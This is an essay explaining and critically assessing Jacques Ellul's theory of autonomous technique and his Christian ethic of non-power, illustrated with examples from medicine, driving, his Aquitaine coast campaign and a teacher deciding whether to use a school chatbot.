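# The Ethics of Non-Power: Jacques Ellul's Case for Refusing What Technology Makes Possible

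## What Ellul means by technique, and why he thinks ordinary ethics cannot steer it

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist and Protestant lay theologian who taught law at the University of Bordeaux. He is best known for arguing that modern societies no longer control the methods they live by and adopt whatever works most efficiently, regardless of moral objections. He proposed non-power as the ethical answer, which means choosing not to do something one is able to do.

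Ellul's books fall into two groups, one on history and sociology, the other on theology and ethics. *Jacques Ellul* (1984), an interview in the American evangelical magazine Christianity Today, sorts all of the roughly 40 volumes he had published by then into these groups. Rognon (2024), in *Theology of Technique*, counts thirty or more in each over his whole career. The sociological books never mention the Bible or Ellul's own faith. The main ones are *The Technological Society* (1954, in English 1964), *The Technological System* (1977) and *The Technological Bluff* (1988). The theological books include biblical commentaries and a planned trilogy on the ethics of freedom, holiness and love, whose last part he never wrote.

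Ellul meant readers to set the two halves of his work, sociology and theology, against each other. Rognon, a philosopher and Reformed pastor in Strasbourg, pairs individual books, matching *The Technological Society*, which is about necessity, with *The Ethics of Freedom*. In interviews from 1994, Ellul said that readers who take only the theology lose contact with actual life, while those who take only the sociology find no way out of the situation it describes, which he called "a world without exit". Rognon traces this method to Kierkegaard, who kept opposed positions in tension without resolving them in a higher synthesis.

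Ellul connected technique with faith early on. In February 1947, two years before he finished writing *The Technological Society*, he gave a talk to Protestant professionals in Bordeaux titled "La technique devant la foi" ("Technique before faith") (Qadri, 2025, *Bibliographie de Jacques Ellul (1912-1994) depuis 1935 jusqu’en 2022*). Admirers of his sociology often skip his religious writing, which Comment's *Jacques Ellul and Technology’s Trade-Off* calls "a grave error". It certainly is one for non-power, because Ellul answers in his religious books the problem he poses in his sociological ones.

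### Technique, autonomy and Gabor's law

Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. The definition comes from his note to the English readers of *The Technological Society*, which *Coming to Grips with Ellul* (2006) reproduces. He added that he did not mean machines, and that efficiency is relative to a given stage of development, so the term covers the best method available at the time. The English word "technology" is a poor guide to this meaning. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, Ellul (2004) complained that people confuse the French *technique* with *technologie*, which by its etymology means discourse about technique.

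Technique, in Ellul's sense, includes more than machines. In a visit to the doctor, the stethoscope and the computer are technique, but so are the ten-minute slot, the online booking form, the standard list of questions and the billing code. Each of these last four replaced a looser way of doing things because it got more patients through the day at less cost.

Rognon reports two steps in Ellul's argument that technique is autonomous. First, each innovation creates the conditions that make the next one necessary, so the process is driven by causes and has no goal. For example, a doctor's practice that takes bookings online finds that some patients fail to turn up, so it needs automatic reminders. The reminders require a database, which then lets a manager compare doctors by the number of patients they see in an hour, though nobody chose the whole arrangement. Second, according to Ellul, nothing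 outside the process redirects it, including politics, economics, morality and religion. He had learned a good deal from Marx, and he granted in *Perspectives on Our Age* that capitalism still exists, but he held that power now lies in technique and no longer in capital. It would follow that a change of owners does not change the direction in which technique develops.

The short form of this thesis is Gabor's law, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor. Rognon gives it as "Whatever can be technically realized will be realized", and adds that this holds whatever the financial cost or the human or ethical consequences. Taken literally, the law is false, since engineers can design far more machines than anyone will pay for. Ellul's 1983 claim was narrower and easier to defend. He wrote that science and technique follow immediate objectives, respond to wider goals only "rarely and accidentally",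 and never develop for the sake of ethical or spiritual ideals. A case in which people gave up an effective and profitable technique on moral grounds would count against this claim.

As a sociologist, Ellul largely agrees with the law, but as a theologian he treats it as an article of faith in a society that has made efficiency sacred. Rognon says that Christian ethics, as Ellul conceives it, disputes the law's necessity. The two positions are compatible only if the law holds because people believe in it and act accordingly, which would make it much less like a law of physics than its wording suggests.

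### The responses Ellul rejects

In "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society" (1983), Ellul examined the usual proposals for guiding technology with ethics and found none of them adequate. Long passages of it appear in *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics*.

Ellul objects to the familiar proposal that techniques are neutral and people should put them to good use, because it considers objects one at a time, while technique is a system and an environment. He insists that the ethical problem "can only be considered in relation to this system". For example, a kind doctor can make good use of a ten-minute appointment, but her kindness has no effect on whether appointments last ten minutes, or on what happens to a practice whose appointments last twenty.

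A more ambitious proposal is to subordinate technique, as a set of means, to worthy ends. Ellul agrees that technique consists of means, but he argues that these means now "obey their own laws". To support this, he distinguishes three kinds of ends: ideals, such as justice or freedom; goals, such as those of a nation; and objectives, such as the particular problem a researcher is trying to solve this year. Research follows the objectives. A government may proclaim justice as its ideal, but that has no connection with what happens in the laboratory, and the theologians and philosophers who care about values cannot require a specialist to drop a line of work for the sake of one.

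This is an empirical claim about who influences whom, and Ellul states it without qualification. Ethics committees and research regulators exist, so he would need to show that they make only minor changes to research and never stop a promising line of it.

Both proposals also assume that somebody can steer technique. In the 1983 essay, Ellul asks who is supposed to take hold of the apparatus and concludes, "No one knows." He considers the passer-by, the worker, the politician, the public at large, the intellectual, the technician, and humanity as a whole. He argues that most politicians cannot grasp technique, that each specialist understands only a tiny portion of it, and that each citizen uses only a tiny portion. Whole classes or communities do not know that technique is a system at all. He thinks "Councils of the Wise", international commissions, and treaties have mostly served to demonstrate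 their own importance.

The question is a good one, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Ellul draws. People can take one drug off the market without understanding all of pharmacology. Ellul would presumably answer that withdrawing one product leaves the system unchanged, because researchers go on looking for the next drug by the same methods and under the same pressures. So the disagreement is about whether technique is one system or very many separable methods. If the methods are separable, piecemeal control can add up to steering without anyone having to master the whole. But if Ellul is right that each technique makes the next one necessary, a ban in one place will mostly shift the effort elsewhere.

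Ellul also argues that even if someone had the knowledge and authority to steer technique, they would already have been shaped by it. A child is born into a technical environment and learns to cross the street at the traffic lights. School prepares the child for technical employment, and then work, consumption, news, television and leisure (he mentions computer games) go on shaping the adult. Ellul calls such people "pre-adapted" and thinks it obvious that they cannot redirect technique independently. A manager who tries to humanize the doctor's practice, for example, will probably begin by measuring patient satisfaction, which is itself a technique.

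This argument applies to Ellul as well. He grew up in the same century as the people he describes, and if early training rules out independent judgment, it is hard to see how he came by his own. His answer is theological. Rognon explains that for Ellul, God is wholly other than the world, and therefore than the technical system, yet close enough to human beings to give them some distance from themselves and from the hold of technical thinking on their imagination. A reader who does not share that belief can still accept that technique shapes people, but will have to say that the shaping is incomplete or find another source for the independence that criticism requires.

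The last response gives up on steering technique and asks people to adapt to it. On this view, technique is the ultimate fact, and sensible people adjust to facts. Feelings, principles and beliefs carried over from older ways of life keep technique from working better, so the ethical task is to clear them away. Ellul, who describes this position with open sarcasm, objects that "Adaptation becomes a moral criterion", so that people judge their own conduct by technique's standard and have nothing left by which to judge technique. In the surgery, the old man who wants to tell a long story before he comes to his symptoms is treated as a scheduling problem, and the remedy is to teach him to be brief. Ellul's objection seems strongest here because it doesn't depend on technique being autonomous. Even if societies could steer technique perfectly well, the existence of a method that works would be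 no reason to call resistance to it a vice.

Ellul instead asks people to change all their habits and values, through either what he calls an existential ethics or a new ontology (an account of what fundamentally exists).

### The texts on non-power, and the problem they face

Ellul worked out his own answer over many years and in scattered places. Using Qadri's entries, one can put the main texts in order:

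- "The Ethics of Non-Power" came out in 1980 in a volume that Melvin Kranzberg edited. The volume contains the proceedings of a colloquium in Haifa and Jerusalem in December 1974, so the argument may well be six years older than its publication date.
- "The Power of Technique and the Ethics of Non-Power" also dates from 1980. It takes up six pages of Kathleen Woodward's collection *The Myths of Information*.
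- "The Search for Ethics in a Technicist Society" first appeared in French in a Brussels collection of 1983, as "Recherche pour une éthique dans une société technicienne".
- *Théologie et technique*, with the subtitle *Pour une éthique de la non-puissance* ("Toward an ethic of non-power"), came out in 2014, twenty years after Ellul's death, and in English in 2024. It contains his longest discussion of the subject.

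Shorter passages occur in *La Subversion du christianisme* (1984) and *Ce que je crois* (1987).

Sources disagree about whether Ellul finished the posthumous book. Rognon, who edited the French text with Ellul's son Yves, says that Ellul completed it but did not manage to publish it. The publisher of Ellul, Gill and colleagues' *Theology and Technique* (2024) describes the same book as incomplete. The publisher says that Ellul drafted it in the 1970s, and that a team including three of his children and a grandson assembled it from his outline, earlier publications he had approved for inclusion, and unpublished essays and notes.

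In two footnotes to a 1981 book, Ellul announced a *Technique et Théologie* as forthcoming, so by then he had a definite book in mind. But Qadri shows that the 2014 volume reprints the 1983 essay, along with an article on Genesis from 1960 and a few pages from 1974. One of its footnotes gives 1967 or 1968 as the expected date of Ellul's study of modern art, which suggests that part of the draft is older than the publisher's date. The safest description is that Ellul planned and outlined the book and wrote the pieces in it, and that the editors assembled the published text. We don't know whether he would have called it finished. For most purposes this matters little, but the order of the chapters may not be his, and gaps in the argument may not be intentional.

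A larger difficulty is that non-power depends on individual choices, such as a researcher leaving an experiment undone or a driver going slower than the car allows, yet Ellul writes in the 1983 essay that particular choices "no longer have much significance" once technique has become a system. If technique is autonomous in the strict sense, such refusals cannot change its course. If they can, the autonomy thesis is too strong as Ellul states it, and the politicians and commissions he dismissed might also be able to change that course.

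## Non-power: being able to act and choosing not to

Ellul avoids this difficulty by no longer judging a refusal by its effect on the system. His reasons begin with a distinction, as Rognon reports it, between power (the capacity to do something), powerlessness (the lack of that capacity) and non-power (having the capacity and choosing not to use it).

Suppose a company sells doctors' practices a program that times every consultation and ranks the doctors by speed. One practice buys it and pins up the ranking each Friday, which is power. A second would do the same but can't afford the license, which is powerlessness. A third exercises non-power by leaving the program switched off, although it came free with the booking system, because the partners don't want to think of patients as minutes. Patients couldn't tell the second practice from the third, since neither times consultations, but the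 second would buy the license if it received a grant.

Non-power presupposes power, so Ellul is not praising weakness, and nobody can practice non-power where they have no means to act. But "capacity" has to be read broadly. Rognon's main practical example is not pursuing innovations when we are unsure of their effects. A laboratory that declines to develop something does not yet have what it is refusing, only the ability to get it. So non-power must include declining to acquire a power as well as declining to use one.

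### The Gospel argument

Ellul bases non-power on the conduct of Jesus, so his argument requires that Jesus really had the power he didn't use. Ellul accepts the traditional doctrine that Jesus was fully human and fully God. In *Si tu es le Fils de Dieu* (1991, "If You Are the Son of God"), he draws from it the unusual inference that every suffering was also a temptation for Jesus, because Jesus, unlike many people who suffer, could always have made it stop. Ferraz (2024), in *A Ética do não-poder de Jacques Ellul*, a doctoral thesis from Rio de Janeiro, follows this book closely and quotes Ellul as insisting that Jesus could have given in. Otherwise, Jesus would only have appeared to refuse.

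Rognon lists four Gospel episodes in which Ellul finds non-power. In the earliest, Jesus asks John the Baptist to baptize him. John baptized people who repented of their sins, and in Matthew's account he protests that he needs to be baptized by Jesus. Jesus gives up his rank by going into the water like everyone else, in an episode that doesn't involve violence.

Jesus also refuses miracles that would display his omnipotence without serving life or love. Ellul's fullest examples are the temptations in the desert. According to Ferraz, Ellul takes the tempter as a figure for humanity rather than a devil with wings and horns, and the proposals as thoughts that arise in Jesus himself. Turning stones into bread would satisfy real hunger, so Ellul concludes from Jesus's refusal that a need does not by itself justify using power. He adds that modern societies justify all their production by needs,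 and can always invent new ones. Ruling all the kingdoms of the world would have let Jesus complete his mission at once, so by declining he gives up power even in a good cause. He also refuses the last proposal, to prove that he is the Son of God.

Jesus does work miracles elsewhere in the Gospels, multiplying loaves for a hungry crowd and healing the sick. But Ellul (1988) argues in *Anarchy & Christianity* that he never worked one to astonish people or to make them recognize him as the Son of God.

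The arrest is the clearest of the four cases because Jesus says what he could do and declines to do it. When one of his companions draws a sword, Jesus tells him to put it away, adding that his Father would send more than twelve legions of angels if he asked. Ellul concludes that there is no legitimate self-defense in Jesus' life, and he extends non-power to cases where a person may die for refusing to use power.

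At the crucifixion, onlookers tell Jesus to come down from the cross if he is the Son of God. The tempter set the same condition in the desert, and Ellul took it as the title of his book. By staying on the cross, Jesus gives up his life and his last chance to prove them wrong. In all four episodes, Ellul sees Jesus practicing what he taught in the Sermon on the Mount about loving one's enemies.

Ellul argues that Jesus's refusal to dominate shows what God is like, so it was neither a vocation peculiar to Jesus nor a tactic for one occasion. In *Anarchy & Christianity* he describes God's power as "a self-limited omnipotence". God limits it because he is love, and nobody can force love. Ellul grants that God uses his full power in the stories of the Flood, the Tower of Babel, and Sodom and Gomorrah, but he thinks the Bible records them because they are abnormal. He says that every Christian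 has the same choice to make as Jesus did.

Ordinary Christians cannot summon angels, but Rognon says people can now do through technique what Jesus did through miracles, so they too must decide which powers to leave unused. The parallel is loose. Jesus could have called the angels by himself, whereas modern power belongs mostly to laboratories, companies and states, and an individual can usually withhold only a small share of it. The episodes also concern Jesus' own safety and standing, so they don't settle what a bystander owes someone else who is under attack.

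Imitating Christ does not give believers a rule in the usual sense, because Ellul holds that God's commands always address individuals. Jesus told one rich young man to sell everything he owned, but "We have no right to generalize the order." *Technological Morality vs. The Ethics of Freedom* (Marques-Rollison, 2024) shows that Ellul extended this idea by distinguishing morality, a group's list of precepts by which it also justifies itself, from ethics, a path that people make as they walk it.

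Ellul calls every believer to non-power and to the same test of whether an act serves life and love or only power. Each person has to work out what to give up, down to how fast to drive. This lets Ellul avoid writing a code, but it also makes it hard to tell when someone has failed to follow the ethic. The partners who leave the timing program off might be practicing non-power, or they might just dislike being timed.

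### Freedom from outside

Ellul believes that freedom in Christ allows people shaped by technique to refuse it, and in *Perspectives on Our Age* he argues that nothing less would be enough. If technique absorbs everything that arises within society, including the revolts against it, then nobody inside society has an independent position from which to judge it. Either technique has become fate, or there is something it cannot absorb, which must be transcendent, coming from outside the world. At this point Ellul writes, "For the moment, I do not choose." He says he is neither defending Christianity nor proving that God exists. He supposes only afterwards that the transcendent is the God whom the Bible describes as revealed in Jesus Christ, and that believers can share this outside vantage point.

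The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that technique absorbs whatever arises, and Ellul weakens that premise in the same book. He says that before 1968 he had thought people were so trapped that they had no resources left. The student revolts and the hippies changed his mind, because they showed that "we were not truly conditioned." Few people in those revolts drew on a transcendent God. Ellul could answer that the technical system, which needed some protest to keep going, had completely absorbed the American counterculture, a view Rognon (2017) recalls in *Le post-humain*, a lecture on transhumanism. Both observations can be true, but then people can gain some distance from technique without God, and Ellul's argument would show only that they need God to keep that distance.

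According to Ellul, believers receive a process of liberation that never finishes. It frees them chiefly from themselves, meaning from their own impulses, ideologies and social conditioning. He takes the Exodus from Egypt as the model, and sees God as a liberator first and a lawgiver second. He reads the Ten Commandments this way too. The Hebrew verb form can be a future as well as an imperative, so "you shall not kill" can also be a promise that you will not have to. Rognon adds that for Ellul a person must be disengaged before engaging in public affairs, because someone who depends on a cause for their sense of worth is not free to serve it well.

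This suggests how faith might produce a refusal. A doctor who believes that a good doctor is a fast one can't leave the timing program off, because without the ranking she would not know whether she was any good. A colleague who thinks her worth comes from God can look at the same ranking with only mild interest. She may still use it to find out why one clinic always runs late. Ellul asks believers to treat technique as a means, not to do without it. Many people without religious faith also get their sense of worth from something other than their work, but Ellul thinks they can't count on it, for the reasons given in his argument about absorption.

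### The sacred, and why refusal profanes it

Ellul believes that people need this distance because they have come to worship technique. As Rognon explains Ellul's reasoning, technique did more than anything else to make the world less sacred, because it turned things people had revered into material for use. But people need something to believe in, so they transferred their reverence to technique itself. In *The New Demons* Ellul writes: "It is not technique which subjugates us, but the sacred transferred onto technique."

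Ellul illustrates this with a story about Soviet schools in the early 1920s. In his account, teachers laid out two flower beds. They planted and tended one, and prayed over the other, where they had planted nothing. When flowers came up only in the first, they told the children that technique makes things grow and prayer does not. Ellul argues that the lesson changed the object of the children's faith but left the attitude of faith intact. He sees the general confidence that better medical techniques will soon defeat cancer as a milder form of the same faith.

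To profane, in this context, means to treat as ordinary something that a society holds sacred. Rognon stresses that it does not mean destroying anything. A person who profanes technique regards its products as simple objects, to use when useful and leave alone when useless or harmful. In the International Jacques Ellul Society's *The Ellul Forum* (2022), Ted Lewis cites a parallel that Ellul drew with the state. Ellul said that when we see the state as a matter of papers, files, typewriters and offices, "we are much less ready to ..." to it. The offices would remain, and people would still pay their taxes.

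Refusal is the plainest way of profaning technique because of Gabor's law. In a society that believes whatever can be done will be done, a new possibility seems obligatory, and someone who could realize it but declines treats it as one option among others. Refusal profanes technique only if it isn't made for the sake of efficiency. A practice that drops the timing program because a rival product is more accurate is still choosing by efficiency, unlike the partners who leave theirs off. The partners have not refuted Gabor's law, which requires only that somebody run the program, as the practice down the road does, but they have shown that the possibility did not compel them.

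The claim that technique is sacred to people is more convincing about efficiency than about machines. Rognon says that anyone who tries to profane the car, the computer or the nuclear power station will be accused of blasphemy, which seems exaggerated, since people constantly complain about computers and openly oppose nuclear power. Marques-Rollison summarizes Ellul's description of a "technical morality" in which success proves that a thing is good and being normal matters more than being good. People treat efficiency like something sacred in the sense that it is hard to defend a slow method in public except by promising that it will eventually save time or money. Even when they criticize a particular application of efficiency, they do so on the grounds that it is inefficient.

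Ellul linked technique, along with money and political power, to what the New Testament calls *exousiai*, the "powers" or "authorities" that stand behind earthly institutions. In *The Ethics of Freedom* he called them spiritual realities independent of human decision, yet he also said that they find expression in human, social realities. Lewis reports that the theologian Marva Dawn, who wrote her dissertation on this subject, found Ellul inconsistent about it. Whether the powers exist independently affects what profanation can achieve. People can weaken the sacredness of technique by no longer revering it if that sacredness consists only of their reverence, but any independent power behind it would remain even if everyone stopped. Ellul believed that Christ's death and resurrection had already defeated such powers, so believers have the more modest task of acting accordingly.

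### Why non-power is not non-violence

Ellul modeled the word "non-power" on "non-violence". Ferraz finds non-violence in Ellul's writing well before his first explicit call to non-power, which Ferraz dates to a 1977 article. The 1974 colloquium in Israel may make that date slightly earlier. In *The Subversion of Christianity*, Ellul says that non-power includes non-violence but is "infinitely more difficult and extensive".

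Non-power is more extensive than non-violence because people can dominate one another without violence. A boycott can ruin a shopkeeper non-violently, but its organizers are deliberately using the force of numbers. Elsewhere, Ellul's list of what a free person gives up includes domination, violence, alienating other people, and exploiting people or nature. He also counts the wish to assert and justify himself among Jesus' temptations. Someone who is perfectly non-violent but has to win every argument may still fall short of non-power.

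Ellul says that choosing non-power "does not exclude an accidental act of violence." This fits badly with his claim that non-power contains non-violence, since an act that breaks the commitment to non-violence ought to break the commitment to non-power too. It is also odd coming from a man who defined his anarchism as, first of all, "an absolute rejection of violence", a line from *Anarchy & Christianity* that the blog Pax on Both Houses reproduces in *Jacques Ellul Christian anarchist* (2014).

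The best way to reconcile these statements is probably to treat non-power as a guide to how a person lives overall, not as a test of each act. Ellul's rejection of violence would then be absolute as a policy. A man who hits out in a panic has done wrong, but he has not come to rely on force, as he would have if he bought a gun in case it happened again. On this reading, the word "accidental" matters because it excludes any violence that a person plans, threatens or keeps in reserve.

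Ellul's main complaint about non-violence is that it implies a social theory and usually has an objective, while non-power has no objective. He describes the life of Jesus as "a love for nothing, a faith for nothing, a gift for nothing", where "for nothing" means without expecting a return. This love is still directed at other people.

This is why Ellul objects to appeals to Gandhi. Defenders of non-violence point out that it worked in India and present it as a strategy for defeating an opponent. In the passage of *Theology and Technique* that Rognon quotes, Ellul replies that they have turned non-violence into one more technique, though "a soft one to be sure". They have accepted that actions must be justified by their results. He would prefer them to say that non-violence is "not efficient (so what?)" but "good, just and true".

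Ellul also makes a practical argument, which is the better of the two. People who adopt non-violence because it works will drop it when it stops working. Ellul thinks this always causes the crisis in non-violent movements, when a violent wing overtakes the rest. "Always" is too strong, and he names no movements in the passage, but the mechanism is real. If members joined because the method wins, a few years of losing give them a reason to leave, and the leaders can offer them no other reason to stay.

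The rest of Ellul's criticism goes too far. Someone can show that non-violence succeeded in India without believing that what fails has no value. They can believe that killing is wrong and also be interested to learn that campaigns can win without it. Ellul would have to show that this interest in success displaces the moral belief. That may happen to some people, but he treats it as logically necessary. His criticism is stronger against people who support non-violence only because it works.

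### Not efficient, and the only chance

Ellul makes two claims for non-power that seem to contradict each other. In *Theology and Technique* he says that it is not efficient, and for that reason is "the only path that is critical of the technical system." In *Ce que je crois* (1987) he writes, "Today, only non-power has a chance to save the world." Rognon quotes both in the same lecture without remarking on any conflict. But saving the world would be a major result, and recommending non-power on that ground makes Ellul look much like the admirers of Gandhi.

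The claim about inefficiency rests on a view of means and ends. Efficiency is the technical system's standard for everything, so anyone who fights the system with a more efficient method has accepted that standard and has probably given the system another method. Ellul finds this idea in the opening of John's Gospel, where a light shines in the darkness. According to Ferraz, he comments that a light that won by force would become darkness. In his interviews, Ellul said that nobody can make a free society with the means of slavery, and he called this the center of his thought. Rognon, in *Réception et recomposition de l’éthique kierkegaardienne chez Jacques Ellul et Bernard Charbonneau*, traces the idea to Kierkegaard, who taught Ellul that means are more decisive than ends, since people seldom reach their ends and live with their means in the meantime.

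Even so, for non-power to be critical, Ellul needs people to choose it without asking whether it is efficient. Inefficiency cannot be what makes it critical, since a badly run tax office is inefficient and offers no criticism of anything. An act chosen this way might have large effects or none. He seems to allow for this when he says in the same interviews that power wins, on any realistic analysis, and yet that Jesus, who appeared powerless, was one of the great movers of history. He adds that the powerless are in the right, which does not mean that they succeed.

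This revision removes the outright contradiction. Ellul attributes efficiency to methods, which people can repeat with fairly predictable results. Some good things, such as friendship, do not work that way. Friends are a great help in hard times, but someone who makes friends for that purpose will end up with contacts instead. Non-power could likewise do good in the world without being a method for doing it. But by writing that non-power is the world's only chance, Ellul gives readers exactly the kind of reason for choosing it that he wanted them to do without.

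Ellul would answer with hope, in the special sense he gives the word *espérance*. French also has *espoir*, the expectation that things will turn out well by some route people can foresee. Rognon explains that for Ellul *espérance* arises precisely when every human way out is closed, and has nothing to do with *espoir*. According to Christianity Today's *Activist and Ethicist, Meet Jacques Ellul*, he based the planned volumes of his ethics on faith, hope and love, paired freedom with hope, and published that volume first because he thought the decisive conflict of the age lay there.

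Hope changes the meaning of "a chance to save the world", because saving it now depends on God and not on refusals alone. This does not promise that all will be well. Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, notes that Ellul rejected both the idea that history moves toward a goal and the idea that human beings are all-powerful within it. In *Anarchy & Christianity*, Ellul says that God devises a plan of rescue when the human situation becomes desperate, but that "This may not always succeed", because human beings have to take part and may fail. A person who refuses is therefore taking part in something whose outcome they do not control.

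He thought about anarchism in the same way. Autonomies' *Jacques Ellul the necessary revolution* (2023) quotes him calling the struggle for an anarchist society essential and the society itself impossible. This is consistent if one distinguishes what a person hopes for from why they act. A nurse sitting with a dying man may hope that he recovers, but she would stay even if she knew he could not. Ellul would likewise go on practicing non-power even if he knew it would save nothing, while the admirers of Gandhi he had in mind would have to stop. So hope does reconcile his two claims as far as motives go.

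It doesn't support the word "only". To justify that word, Ellul needs his sociological claim that every effective remedy feeds the system it was meant to cure, and an episode from his own life seems to contradict that claim. In the 1970s he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau organized resistance to a huge state plan for developing the coast of Aquitaine. Rognon credits them with saving a good part of it from concrete. That looks like ordinary politics that worked. Ellul could reply that losing a few resorts barely affected the system, and he may be right, but that part of the coast was still spared.

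Evidence also can't count for or against hope in Ellul's sense, because that hope begins where human prospects end. "A chance", in that sentence, is therefore not an estimate anyone could check or improve. Readers who share his faith will not mind, because they never based their trust on an estimate. Other readers can agree that some things are worth doing whether or not they succeed, but he gives them no reason to think that non-power, and nothing else, might save the world.

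## What the ethic asks people to refuse, and what it lets them use

People who accept non-power have to decide what to leave undone. In the 1983 essay, Ellul gives his ethic four parts: non-power, freedom, conflict and transgression. Non-power is the refusal, and the other three describe how someone becomes able to refuse and what they should expect when they do.

Freedom matters because people can leave a power unused for poor reasons, such as timidity or a wish to look principled. Rognon reports Ellul's complaint that freedom in a technical society has shrunk to choosing one technical object over another, such as one phone over five others. The choice that matters is whether to have the object at all or live just as well without it. Ellul also distrusts people who oppose things because their friends do. For him, the opposite of conformity is discernment, so someone who gives up their phone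 because everyone they know is doing so is still conforming.

Conflict looks out of place in this list. Spencer Greenhalgh, who studies educational technology at the University of Kentucky, has come across it in several of Ellul's writings on non-power, and he writes in *on Grok, other LLMs, and epistemology* that it surprises him a little every time. He explains that technique encourages and requires unity, whereas Ellul thinks a society must disagree, debate and discuss to survive.

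The pursuit of efficiency creates pressure for unity. If one method is the most efficient, further argument seems only to hold up the work. Many methods also work better when everyone uses them in the same way. A hospital runs more smoothly with one admission form than with nine, so a head nurse who insists that her patients need different questions seems like a nuisance, even though she may be the only person who has noticed what the form leaves out.

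Plenty of conflict does nobody any good, so Ellul can't be recommending all of it. He is best read as using non-power and conflict to limit each other. Non-power rules out trying to dominate an opponent, which excludes most of the conflicts people rightly fear. Conflict keeps non-power from becoming a private habit that troubles no one. The head nurse shouldn't try to get the hospital's manager fired, but she shouldn't just quietly fill in the form either.

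Transgression means breaking the rules that technique imposes. Rognon (2025), in *Frente a crise ecológica, o desafio do não-poder*, uses the word almost interchangeably with profanation, but it is useful to distinguish them. Profanation means no longer revering efficiency, which people can do without anybody noticing, but they transgress a rule only by doing something it forbids or not doing something it requires.

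One rule the ethic asks people to break is Gabor's law. Rognon pairs it with another, named after the Danish physicist Søren Larsen, which holds that technical solutions will solve the problems technique causes. Larsen's name is also given to the feedback that occurs when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. Ellul expects a similar loop with technical remedies, because each creates new problems that call for further remedies. On his view, people may sometimes have to refuse the remedy as well as the original device.

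### Technique as a means

People who practice non-power can still use technique, provided they treat it as a means. Ellul describes this attitude in a passage of *Théologie et technique* that Greenhalgh translates in *what I dislike about AI isn't the tech*. Ellul writes that such people would no longer choose what is fastest, most efficient or most perfect. He adds, "I do not say that one would systematically choose the slowest." They would lose interest in such qualities.

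Taken literally, that is too strong, since anyone buying an ambulance should care how fast it goes. A better version uses Ellul's own test of whether an act serves life and love or only power. Speed matters when it gets a patient to the hospital, but nobody has to want it for its own sake. Someone practicing non-power could therefore own a fast car if they could say what the speed was for.

Ellul's ethic would also require people to admit the harm done by the techniques they use. He holds that technique is ambivalent, meaning that the same technique produces good and destructive effects together and nobody can keep only the good ones. A family that buys a car to visit a grandmother in the country adds to the traffic outside someone else's home, however kind their reason for driving. Ellul would let them buy the car, but he would expect them to acknowledge the traffic as well as the visits.

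Rognon adds two examples of non-power to those about uncertain innovations and slower driving. People can refuse to compete at work and can teach their children or students through cooperation.

Driving is the simplest case. A driver who keeps to the speed limit because of the cameras is only obeying the law. Non-power begins when a driver could legally go faster and chooses not to. He bears the delay himself, and other people on the road are a little safer.

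Ellul also used a car to describe a whole society. In 1983 he imagined a passenger who warns the driver to slow down and perhaps stop for a while. The driver, drunk on speed, ignores the warning, and the car stops only when it hits a wall. Rognon says Ellul was distinguishing a chosen reduction in economic growth from a recession. Non-power differs from powerlessness in the same way, because it is chosen. The image also gives a reason to choose restraint early, while that is still possible.

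Refusing to compete at work can also harm other people. A surveyor who won't fight rivals for contracts may have to lay off her assistant, who never agreed to the principle. Refusing competition also can't mean abolishing every contest. Greenhalgh writes in *Non-Power* that reading about Ellul's ethic made a difference when he next went to a children's soccer game. Children can hardly play soccer without trying to score, so the ethic presumably changes how much the result matters, perhaps above all to the parents.

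The advice about uncertain innovations is the hardest to apply. Every innovation has uncertain effects, and Ellul believes that bad effects always accompany the good. If uncertainty were reason enough to refuse an innovation, nobody could introduce a new vaccine, and people who had not chosen to refuse it would fall ill. A more workable rule would demand greater certainty where the possible harm is greater or harder to undo. But that requires weighing consequences, and Ellul doesn't explain how to do that.

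### The ascetic city and the Aquitaine coast

Ellul had been thinking about restraint on a larger scale since he was 23. In 1935 he and Charbonneau signed *Directives pour un manifeste personnaliste* ("Guidelines for a Personalist Manifesto"). Personalism was a French movement that put the person ahead of the market and the state. Ellul later broke with the movement's main circle, around the review *Esprit*, because he found it too Parisian.

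The manifesto called for "an ascetic city". In the passages that Rognon quotes, the two friends wanted a revolution against both poverty and riches, one that would change customs, habits and ways of thinking, down to a person's lunch and newspaper. In a "voluntary city", everyone would find what they needed to live, even if only a minimum, as long as it balanced material and spiritual needs.

Rognon sees the seeds of Ellul's later thought here, and the resemblance to non-power is clear, since such a city could produce more but would choose not to. But some residents would rather be rich, and calling the austerity "voluntary" doesn't settle what happens to them. They could move away if there were somewhere else to go, but if the revolution succeeded everywhere, they would have to live with an austerity they hadn't chosen.

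Charbonneau, who considered himself an agnostic as an adult, had loved the outdoors since his days as a Protestant scout. Ellul said that Charbonneau had taught him to think and to be a free man, and had introduced him, a thorough city dweller, to nature. In the late 1930s they divided the work, with Ellul writing about technique and Christian ethics and Charbonneau about the state and ecology.

They acted on these ideas in the 1970s by organizing a committee against the plans of the Mission Interministérielle d'Aménagement de la Côte Aquitaine, the state body in charge of developing the coast. Rognon, who is sympathetic to them, thinks they kept much of it from becoming a second Côte d'Azur. He doesn't compare what the planners intended with what they built, or ask how much of the plan the planners would have dropped anyway for lack of money. The committee probably deserves some of the credit,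 but it is hard to say how much.

The campaign was less clearly an example of non-power. The committee's members could not have built a marina, so they were not refusing to use a power they had. The state had that power, and they were trying to make it hold back. They practiced conflict, and their campaign fits Ellul's account of conflict well because they disputed a project that its planners expected to carry out smoothly.

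The campaign also had an objective, and Ellul criticized non-violence for having one. The best answer to this criticism is his requirement that people be free of a cause before they take it up, which Rognon calls "disengaged engagement". Ellul hoped this would protect people from frantic activism, the pursuit of efficiency regardless of the consequences, and the illusion that they can save the planet by themselves. He thought they should regard their own political work as provisional, even useless.

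A member of the committee may want to win, but he must be able to accept losing. If winning required something shabby, such as inventing a scandal about one of the planners, a member who needed to win would be tempted, while one acting as Ellul recommends would let the resort be built. Organized opposition fits the ethic on these terms, although an outsider watching an honest campaign could not tell which members were able to accept losing.

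### A teacher and a chatbot

Suppose a school buys a chatbot and invites its history teacher to use it to plan lessons, grade essays and help students with their reading. Because she has access to it, she can practice non-power by choosing not to use it. A colleague tells her that generative AI is here to stay, so the responsible thing is to learn to use it properly and teach the students to do the same. In *two things that bug me about arguments that generative AI is inevitable*, Greenhalgh finds this argument somewhat compelling.

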